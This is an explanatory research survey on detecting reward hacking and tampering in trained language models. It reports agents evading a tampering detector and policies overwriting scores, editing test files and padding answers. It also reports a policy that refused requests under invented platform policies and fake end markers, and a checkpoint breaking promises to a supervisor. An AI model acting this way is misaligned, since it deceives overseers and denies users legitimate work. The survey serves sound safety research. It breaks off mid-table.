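*Decoupled approval* removes the reward for tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and is trained only on a rating of the other. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. The policy chooses each action half the time. Under ordinary approval, the honest action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 10, so training favors tampering. Under decoupled approval, both ratings rise by an average of 5, because the agent carries out the tampering action half the time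 whichever action is rated. The honest action then averages 6 and the tampering action averages 5, so training favors the honest action.

The proof behind this method assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. An action that raised only its own rating would break the guarantee. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Their ratings also came from a network trained on the true rewards, which a developer would not have for a real task.

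A detector that catches one agent's tampering can fail against an agent trained to avoid detection. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labeled episodes to recognize tampering, and it caught all the tampering by a held-out standard agent. They then trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty, and ended any episode that the detector judged more likely than not to involve tampering. This agent learned to evade the detector by spinning between the two blocks and moving each one slightly at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Roger and colleagues did not train anything to evade their detectors, so their scores don't show how well the detectors would work against such training.

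Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, not only to penalize it. This is safer if the agent never trained against that detector. Otherwise, a lack of alarms could mean that the agent has stopped tampering or has learned to avoid detection.

Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, a small check that a design should pass before anyone relies on it. REALab can show that a training method encourages tampering or that a detector misses a known case. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the result depends on details such as how close the blocks are to the apples.

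A low tampering rate can also result from an agent's failure to learn the task. *MONA* trained an agent in Camera Dropbox, the grid where an agent can block a camera and push in a second box, to maximize only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. With a perfect overseer, the agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced this overseer with a learned one and trained for far fewer steps. The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Because it had mostly failed to learn the task, the absence of hacking is little evidence that a learned overseer would prevent tampering by a more capable agent.

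## Scoring the same work with evaluators the policy was not trained on

A high score can still be undeserved when clean regrading and sensor checks detect no interference with the grader. Developers can look for the reason by giving the same saved work to a held-out evaluator, one whose scores were not used in training the policy. Because the work is identical, any difference between the scores must come from the evaluators or random noise.

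The comparison is most useful when the evaluators differ in only one respect. If a developer replaces the judge but keeps its instructions, a disagreement points to mistakes in judging, while if the developer keeps the judge and removes the instructions, a disagreement points to the instructions. A single gold-score curve comes from an evaluator that differs in both, so it can reveal a gap without showing which part of the grader is responsible.

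### Finding the judge's mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, applies this method to medical and science questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. During training, one language model, the *training verifier*, judged whether the policy's answers met each criterion in a rubric. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers using the same rubrics and grading prompt.

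In both medicine and science, the researchers trained the policy once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

A weak verifier makes mistakes from the start, so counting its errors doesn't show whether the policy is learning to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, using 300 test prompts per subject. At each checkpoint, let A be the total weight of the criteria that the verifier credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. Let B be the part of A that belongs to criteria all three panel members reject. The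 *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{B}{A}$$

Here is a made-up example with one medical prompt:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier's previous mark | Verifier's mark now | Panel members who credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends urgent care | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Asks about current medication | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
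| Names two warning signs | 4 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Explains the danger of delay | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited weight is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The credit for asking about medication is the only one the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 3/12, or 25%. If two rejections were enough, the credit for warning signs would count as well, and the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. The credit for explaining the danger of delay is also wrong, but it isn't new, so the formula leaves it out.

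Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise was similar, about 25 percentage points, for larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak verifier on the medical questions.

The starting figures of 39% and 63% mostly reflect the weak verifier's errors, so only the rise from them is evidence of growing exploitation. The rate probably didn't rise just because the policy ran out of real improvements, leaving mainly random changes in the verifier's marks. Random changes should remove about as much credit as they add, but the weak verifier's total reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off.

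HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians, supports this reading. With the weak verifier, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was 0.316 at step 450, close to its peak.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, and in 35% it credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier of the same kind may therefore make the same types of mistakes less often.

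The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its unanimous rejections with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for passes and fails and here has a maximum of 100. The panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and 80.2 and 80.1 for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. These scores are evidence that the panel is more accurate than the weak verifier, but hardly any evidence that it is more accurate than the strong one. When the panel rejects credit that the strong verifier gave, it is therefore less clear which of them is right.

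### Finding the rubric's mistakes

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the starting model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favored the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

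On the judges' scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy's answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics may explain these changes, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The researchers did not test this explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

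The prompt for the judges without a rubric still told them to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These are sensible standards for medical advice, but someone who cares more about completeness might judge the answers differently. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences.

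HealthBench did not reveal this problem. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved on HealthBench even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about 76% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, so a benchmark not used in training can still reward the same excess.

### Both mistakes are proxy divergence

A verifier that misapplies its rubric and a rubric that omits something both make an intact grader reward the wrong work. If the panel's score under the same rubric stands in for the rubric correctly applied, it divides proxy divergence into two parts:

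$$\text{clean} - \text{intended} = (\text{clean} - \text{panel}) + (\text{panel} - \text{intended})$$

Suppose a training verifier gives a set of answers an average of 0.70, the panel gives them 0.40 under the same rubric, and their intended value is 0.30 on the same scale. The verifier's mistakes account for 0.30 of the 0.40 gap between the training score and the intended value, and the rubric accounts for the other 0.10. A stronger verifier could remove the verifier's share of the gap, but the remaining 0.10 can only be removed by improving the rubric.

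This equation has no term for tampering. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies could only write answers, so they could not change the verifier's code or records. If an agent in the example had overwritten its recorded score with 1.00, the difference between the record and the panel would be 0.60. Half of that would come from manipulation, but only clean regrading with the original verifier could reveal this.

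Held-out unit tests, like OWE-Bench's hidden cases, have the same limitation. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents coding problems in an environment where the agents could hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A program that fails the held-out tests may come from either hack or from an honest mistake. The researchers also used a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. They found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

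### A warning sign from the policy itself

Three frontier models are expensive to run on every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers per question. They then measured how probable the policy would have found those same answers without the rubric. Writing o for an answer, |o| for its length in tokens, x for the question and C for the rubric, the *self-internalization gap* is the average of

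$$\frac{\ln \pi(o \mid x) - \ln \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}$$

over all these answers. For example, if the log-probability per token averages −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward 0 as the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric.

In all four main training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise early in training tend to correlate, so the turning points are better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to 0 within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. Under the weak verifiers, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not reveal the turning point.

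However, answers that satisfy a bad rubric can also close the gap. Under the strong verifiers, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. A developer can therefore use the gap to detect when training has stopped teaching the policy to follow the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric is worth following.

### Can a biased judge produce the same trend?

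If the held-out judge is stricter than the training judge, the two will disagree even when there is no reward hacking. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rubric Dropout* that developers should ignore the size of the gap and watch how it changes. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores fall during training while the other's rise.

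Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to HealthBench's harder questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

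The direction of each curve matters more than the widening gap, because a judge's bias need not be a constant number of points. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, give the expected score of a judge with fixed error rates. If r is the share of criteria that the answers really meet, ρ⁺ the rate at which the judge credits unmet criteria and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects met ones, the judge's average score is

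$$\rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,r$$

Suppose the training judge is perfect, while the held-out judge wrongly rejects half of the met criteria but makes no other errors. As the fraction of criteria actually met, r, rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the training judge's score matches it, but the held-out judge's score rises only from 0.15 to 0.45. The gap between the scores triples even though the policy has improved without any hacking. Fixed error rates can't make a judge's score fall as r rises, though, as long as its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to less than 1.

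A judge's error rates can also change as the policy changes. If Claude missed more correct statements as the answers grew longer, the scores it gave could fall even as the answers improved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and also examined the answers. Those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On a separate set of science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

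The researchers also changed the training so that each step ignored a random part of every rubric. If the policy had been exploiting criteria that were always present, this should make the exploits less reliable. With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on the medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on the science ones. The training reward hardly changed. These results fit the explanation that the original policy was exploiting a fixed rubric, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

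### Changing the form or the content

A held-out judge may reward the same superficial features as the training judge. An *evaluator stress test* checks for this by having the same judge score controlled edits of the work. Some edits change only the form, such as removing headings or rephrasing sentences, while others keep the form and change the content, such as replacing a correct dose with a dangerous one. A good judge's score should change much more for the wrong dose than for the missing headings.

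Suppose an answer scores 0.90, drops to 0.60 when its headings are removed, and still scores 0.88 when its dose is changed to a wrong one. The judge's score depends heavily on presentation and barely reflects a serious error. Developers have to check that a change meant to affect only the form doesn't also change the meaning, because if it does, a lower score may be deserved.

Gupta and Joshi describe a result of this kind for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. When researchers trained a policy against one of these models and then rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The review also reports that when an answer was only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, the judge Llama-3-70B accepted it as correct up to 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

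There is less evidence on how well stress tests detect reward hacking. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an early version of the work on these tests, reports 78.4% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 81.7% recall (the share of hacks caught) on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. But these figures are for six detectors combined, including one that compared the training reward with a measure of the true objective and another that checked for unauthorized changes to the reward code. The study also doesn't describe changes to form or content. The figures therefore don't show how well stress tests work, or how well the system distinguishes a flawed proxy from tampering.

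### Judges that share blind spots

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51.

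Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, written φ̄, into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

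With the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges may be more or less correlated than that, since they were newer models doing a different task. Their unanimous rejections are still weaker evidence than three independent rejections, and their unanimous approval could reflect a shared mistake.

A policy can learn to exploit such mistakes during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, which was also Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier. They had it score answers from 0 to 9 and used the scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, reasoned first. The researchers then trained three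 policies against the small judges and had the gold judge grade the results.

The non-reasoning judges produced the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose to nearly 9 while the gold score eventually fell. With the larger reasoning judges, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, so the problem appeared solved from the scores alone. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

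One of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising its own refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected about 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

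The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, above the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2% there. The other two policies, based on Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark.

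Liu and colleagues traced part of the effect to how the small judges were trained. They trained two more reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without showing them its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges did not fool the gold judge, and its scores for those policies showed ordinary reward hacking. Yet on fixed answers, the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 85.1 and 85.9 out of 100. The gold judge never scored the policy during training, but the judge that did had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning and apparently picked up a weakness from it.

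Gupta and Joshi describe this as hacking that moved to the gold judge, and they list protecting such judges as an open problem. The case is also borderline between proxy divergence and manipulation because the fake end marker is part of the answer being judged, and agreement among judges can't determine which it is.

An evaluator may become less reliable during training even if it has no connection to the training judge. Researchers at Aether Research, in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, report that training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes degraded a separate deception probe, and that training against the probe sometimes degraded the monitor. They recommend relying on a held-out measure only when there is some evidence, or a theoretical reason, to expect it to stay reliable through training.

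### Reading the pattern of agreement

Suppose a piece of work has a high recorded score. Developers can rerun the original training grader on the saved input, then show the same input to a panel with the same rubric and to judges without one. The table assumes that they have ruled out random noise:

| Training grader, rerun | Panel, same rubric | Judges without the rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
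| Low | Low | Low | Something changed the grader or the recorded score, possibly the policy |
| High | Low | Low | The training grader misapplies the rubric |
| High | High | Low | The rubric rewards the wrong thing, or the other judges have different standards |
| High | Low | High | The work is good in a way that the rubric omits, and the training grader credited it by mistake |
| High | High | High | The work is good, the judges share a blind spot, or the saved input is false |

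Only the top row suggests tampering, and distinguishing it from the row below requires rerunning the original grader. Full agreement is the hardest pattern to interpret because a corrupted input can mislead every evaluator at once. If a coding agent runs no tests but writes a log reporting that they all passed, the training grader and a panel may all give full marks after reading that log. Adding judges from other companies would not help, because they would read the same false log. Similarly, a photograph held in front of a camera would mislead every judge that sees only the video.

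Developers therefore need to give at least one evaluator evidence the policy could not have altered, such as the result of running the program in a fresh environment or a recording from a separate camera. If the original grader's score drops when it receives the true test results, the false log had inflated the measurement. If the score stays high, the evaluators may still share a blind spot, and someone has to read a sample of the work, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the fake refusals.

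## Changing the grader and watching whether the behavior follows

Comparing evaluators on saved work shows how they judge what the policy has already done. Developers can also change the grader and observe what the policy does next. The outcome is then how often the policy does something, such as padding its answers or editing a test file, and not how well it scores. Developers can make the change in three ways:

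- Continue training with a different reward model or judge.
- Keep the same grader but move it where the policy can't reach it, then continue training.
- Leave the reward alone and change what the model believes the grader rewards.

### What a new grader or a locked one should do

Suppose a policy writes reports, and grader A mistakenly favors long ones. Grader B penalizes padding. The policy can also submit a useless report and overwrite the recorded score with a 1, unless the developers lock the grader. The average scores are:

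| What the policy does | Grader A, exposed | Grader B, exposed | Grader A, locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pads the report | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Overwrites the score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores better than the alternatives. When grader A is exposed, both hacks score higher than honest work. After a switch to grader B, padding scores lower than honest work, so retraining should reduce it. Overwriting still gets a 1 and should persist. If grader A is locked instead, overwriting should decline because it no longer raises the score, while padding should persist because it still scores 0.9.

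A policy that exploits a proxy should therefore change its behavior when the grader's flaws change, while one that overwrites the measurement should keep doing so until it loses access. This is inferred from the rewards, not shown by experiment, and it holds only under certain conditions.

The policy has to train under the new conditions, because a frozen policy gets no feedback from its grader. Habits of padding and overwriting would both persist after the switch to grader B. Even retraining can leave a habit in place if the policy almost never does anything else. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. If the policy pads 99% of its reports and every padded report scores 0.2, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain an honest report to learn from.

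The new grader also has to penalize the old exploit. If grader B also rewards length, as grader A does, padding will persist and could be mistaken for tampering. If grader B neither rewards nor penalizes padding, training will do little to remove it.

Some tampering also depends on how the grader works. Putting a photograph in front of a camera fools only a grader that uses the camera, so it would stop earning reward if the developers switched to a scale. Retraining with a new grader can therefore distinguish overwriting the result from hacks that depend on how the grader works, but those hacks include tampering with the grader's inputs as well as exploiting a flawed proxy. The model must also have as much access to the new grader as it had to the old one, or overwriting may stop simply because the model can no longer do it.

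A control run helps with several of these problems. Developers can copy one checkpoint and train each copy under a different column of the table, keeping grader A exposed in one copy as the control. If padding falls just as much in the control, the new grader didn't cause the change. Something common to all the copies could have caused it, such as a KL penalty that pulls them back toward the original model and away from their hacks.

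### Policies learn the flaw their grader has

There is good evidence that a grader's flaws determine which hack a policy learns. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on arithmetic problems in which researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Policies also adapt to checkers that wrongly reject answers. One learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

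The same experiments show why a partial change of grader can mislead. When the researchers substituted a correct checker on every tenth training step, policies that had stalled before still stalled, only later. Preventing a collapse required using the correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A developer who expected a better grader to eliminate every proxy exploit might have mistaken this persistence for tampering.

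Wang, Hao and colleagues varied a judge's flaw more systematically in CHERRL (June 2026), the environment behind their self-praise experiments. Every run started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and kept the same main judge. Only the feature that earned a bonus of 0.5 changed. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with that feature had both passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step. The table gives that step, with the range across thresholds in brackets:

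| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Warm or polite phrases | Not exploited | 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| A fixed format | 301 (301–443) | Not exploited |

To explain the differences in timing, the researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones, using answers from the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words and 0.53 for self-praise. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, possibly because ordinary training reinforces a feature that happens to accompany good answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus.

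Three exploited features per dataset are too few to establish this relationship, and the size of the bonus also affected when hacking began. When the bonus for the chosen words in medical answers was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, hacking began at step 70 instead of step 133.

These runs show that different flaws lead to different hacks, but each run began from the original model, so they don't show whether a learned hack fades once developers repair the flaw. The policies could only write answers, so the runs also provide no comparison with overwriting.

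In the runs with the two unexploited bonuses, the judge had a known flaw, but the policy did not learn to use it within the training time. The researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those kinds of answer. So if a hack disappears after a change of grader and no new one replaces it, the new grader may still have a flaw that the policy hasn't found.

### Finding when a hack began

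Retraining is expensive, so developers benefit from knowing when a behavior began and which flaw to repair. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an auditing agent that searches training logs for both. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not how much of a score came from the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and measures how common the suspected feature is at steps in between. It then examines the steps where the feature becomes more common.

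With the language model Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when it began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the fixed-format run, where the agent chose step 383 instead of 301. Hacking developed gradually in that run, and step 383 is within the range that the different thresholds gave.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same Qwen model and by 45 to 70 steps with three Claude models. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of the policy's reasoning and answers missed three of the six runs. So the auditing agent's procedure seems to have helped, in addition to the choice of language model.

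The agent was less reliable at naming the flaw. When the judge rewarded certain words in medical answers, the agent reported that the answers were getting longer, even though it cited the rewarded phrase "feel free" as evidence. It described the warm and polite phrases as commentary that padded the answers. A developer who relied on these labels might correct a preference for length and leave the preference for those words in place. The evaluation also included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

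### Taking access away

The evidence on removing access is less direct. Exploits fell in Thaman's hardened environment, but the models were not retrained there. Beam did train with an isolated verifier, but it still tried to cheat in some later trials. Developers should therefore count failed attempts too, because they show that the policy still tends to cheat.

A short decline in tampering is also weak evidence that it has ended. In a coding experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts failed and hacking declined, but later attempts succeeded and hacking returned. The rebound was most likely when honest work earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. If a lock has a gap, a policy might stop tampering and later resume, so developers need to keep training well past the first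 decline.

### Changing what the model believes

Retraining changes the policy that the developers want to understand. The remaining intervention changes the policy less, by altering what the model believes about its grader. It tests for *reward-seeking*, meaning behavior that depends causally on what the model believes its grader rewards. Once a policy comes to believe that its grader dislikes flattery, it should stop flattering people if it did so because it expected a reward, but continue if it did so out of habit.

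Describing the grader in the prompt sometimes changes a model's belief about what the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 answered 4.

But a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes transcripts in which a model chooses the user's preference over the one the prompt attributes to the grader, because it expects graders to reward that choice. A reward-seeking model would then look loyal to the user. The researchers selected these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

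Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead change the belief through *synthetic document finetuning*. They train the model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. The model later encounters an ordinary task whose prompt doesn't mention the claim. Their contrastive version works as follows:

1. Choose a neutral feature with two incompatible forms. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a one-line *comprehension* or with a longer *for-loop*.
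2. Choose an opposing authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, whose preference will conflict with the grader's.
3. Generate about 4,600 documents for each authority, describing what it prefers. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, because the trained model might simply imitate it.
4. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
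5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let f be the feature, here comprehensions, and ¬f its alternative. Write G for the grader, D for the opposing authority and R for the rate at which a copy uses f. The *grader gap* is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would favor the opposing authority. When averaging across features, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

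The opposing authority is needed because changing a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that graders like comprehensions, it may assume that users like them too and write them for that reason. This kind of inference undermined early experiments. In one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law that favored comprehensions. It adopted comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

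Giving users the opposite preference from the grader rules out this explanation, but each comparison rules it out only for the authority being compared with the grader. If the documents say that the grader's preference conflicts with European law, the model could still assume that users agree with the grader.

### Results from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. They used three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The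 increase was uneven, and on one set of tasks the gap between the grader and users probably fell.

The researchers then tested a feature with more at stake. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only with a tool that it had to promise a supervisor never to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

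| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before this finetuning. Believing that its grader rewards completion therefore made little difference, while believing that its grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behavior. In a second test, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

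A rival explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. In the coding-style experiments, it did mention their content more often in its reasoning. The researchers repeated that analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But on the ten sets of tasks added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on little data. The rise remained when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length. They suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide to test whether the late checkpoint simply associates graders with code, but they had not yet run that experiment.

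### Checking the method on models with known dispositions

This kind of measurement needs to be tested on cases where researchers already know the answer. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On Python comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points.

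On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the unmodified model already leaned toward the grader. When the researchers asked each version directly whom it optimized for, the user-pleasing one named users 82% of the time and the grader-pleasing one named the grader 99% of the time.

That explanation is plausible, and training did move the gap toward users on all four task sets. Still, the result suggests a change in the gap is better evidence than its sign. Comparing a model before and after training also reduces the effect of documents that happen to make one authority more persuasive.

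The method also gave the expected result on two models trained outside the study. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that one behavior.

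### Open problems

Højmark and colleagues caution that a gap near zero would be hard to interpret in a new model, because it could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the new belief never influenced its work. They needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and a model that recalls a fact when asked may not use it during a task. On one feature in the promise-breaking task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the invented preferences in only about 1% of its answers. They expect this problem to be worse on long, complex tasks, where reward-seeking would matter more.

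The finetuning can also change more than the intended belief, while any conclusion about the original model assumes that only that belief changed. The researchers did not check this directly by comparing the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Future models may also recognize invented documents as false. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for such doubts and found no clear cases, but a model could have doubts without writing them down.

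The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and it doesn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further modification. Either motive would produce a grader gap. To tell them apart, researchers could change what the model believes approval leads to, such as whether graders can affect its future.

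### A reward-seeking model need not tamper

The grader gap measures a disposition, so it doesn't show whether a reward hack came from a flawed proxy or from manipulated measurement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped. It could do this out of narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns the reward. They also distinguish reward-seeking from grader awareness, since a model can notice its grader without trying to satisfy it.

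The two models from Redwood illustrate the difference. After the belief finetuning, the researchers gave each of them coding tasks with one test that contradicted the others, and counted how often the model edited the test file:

| Model | Average grader gap on comprehensions | Edited the test file |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 33 points | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 86 points | 2% |
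| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 2 points | 0% |
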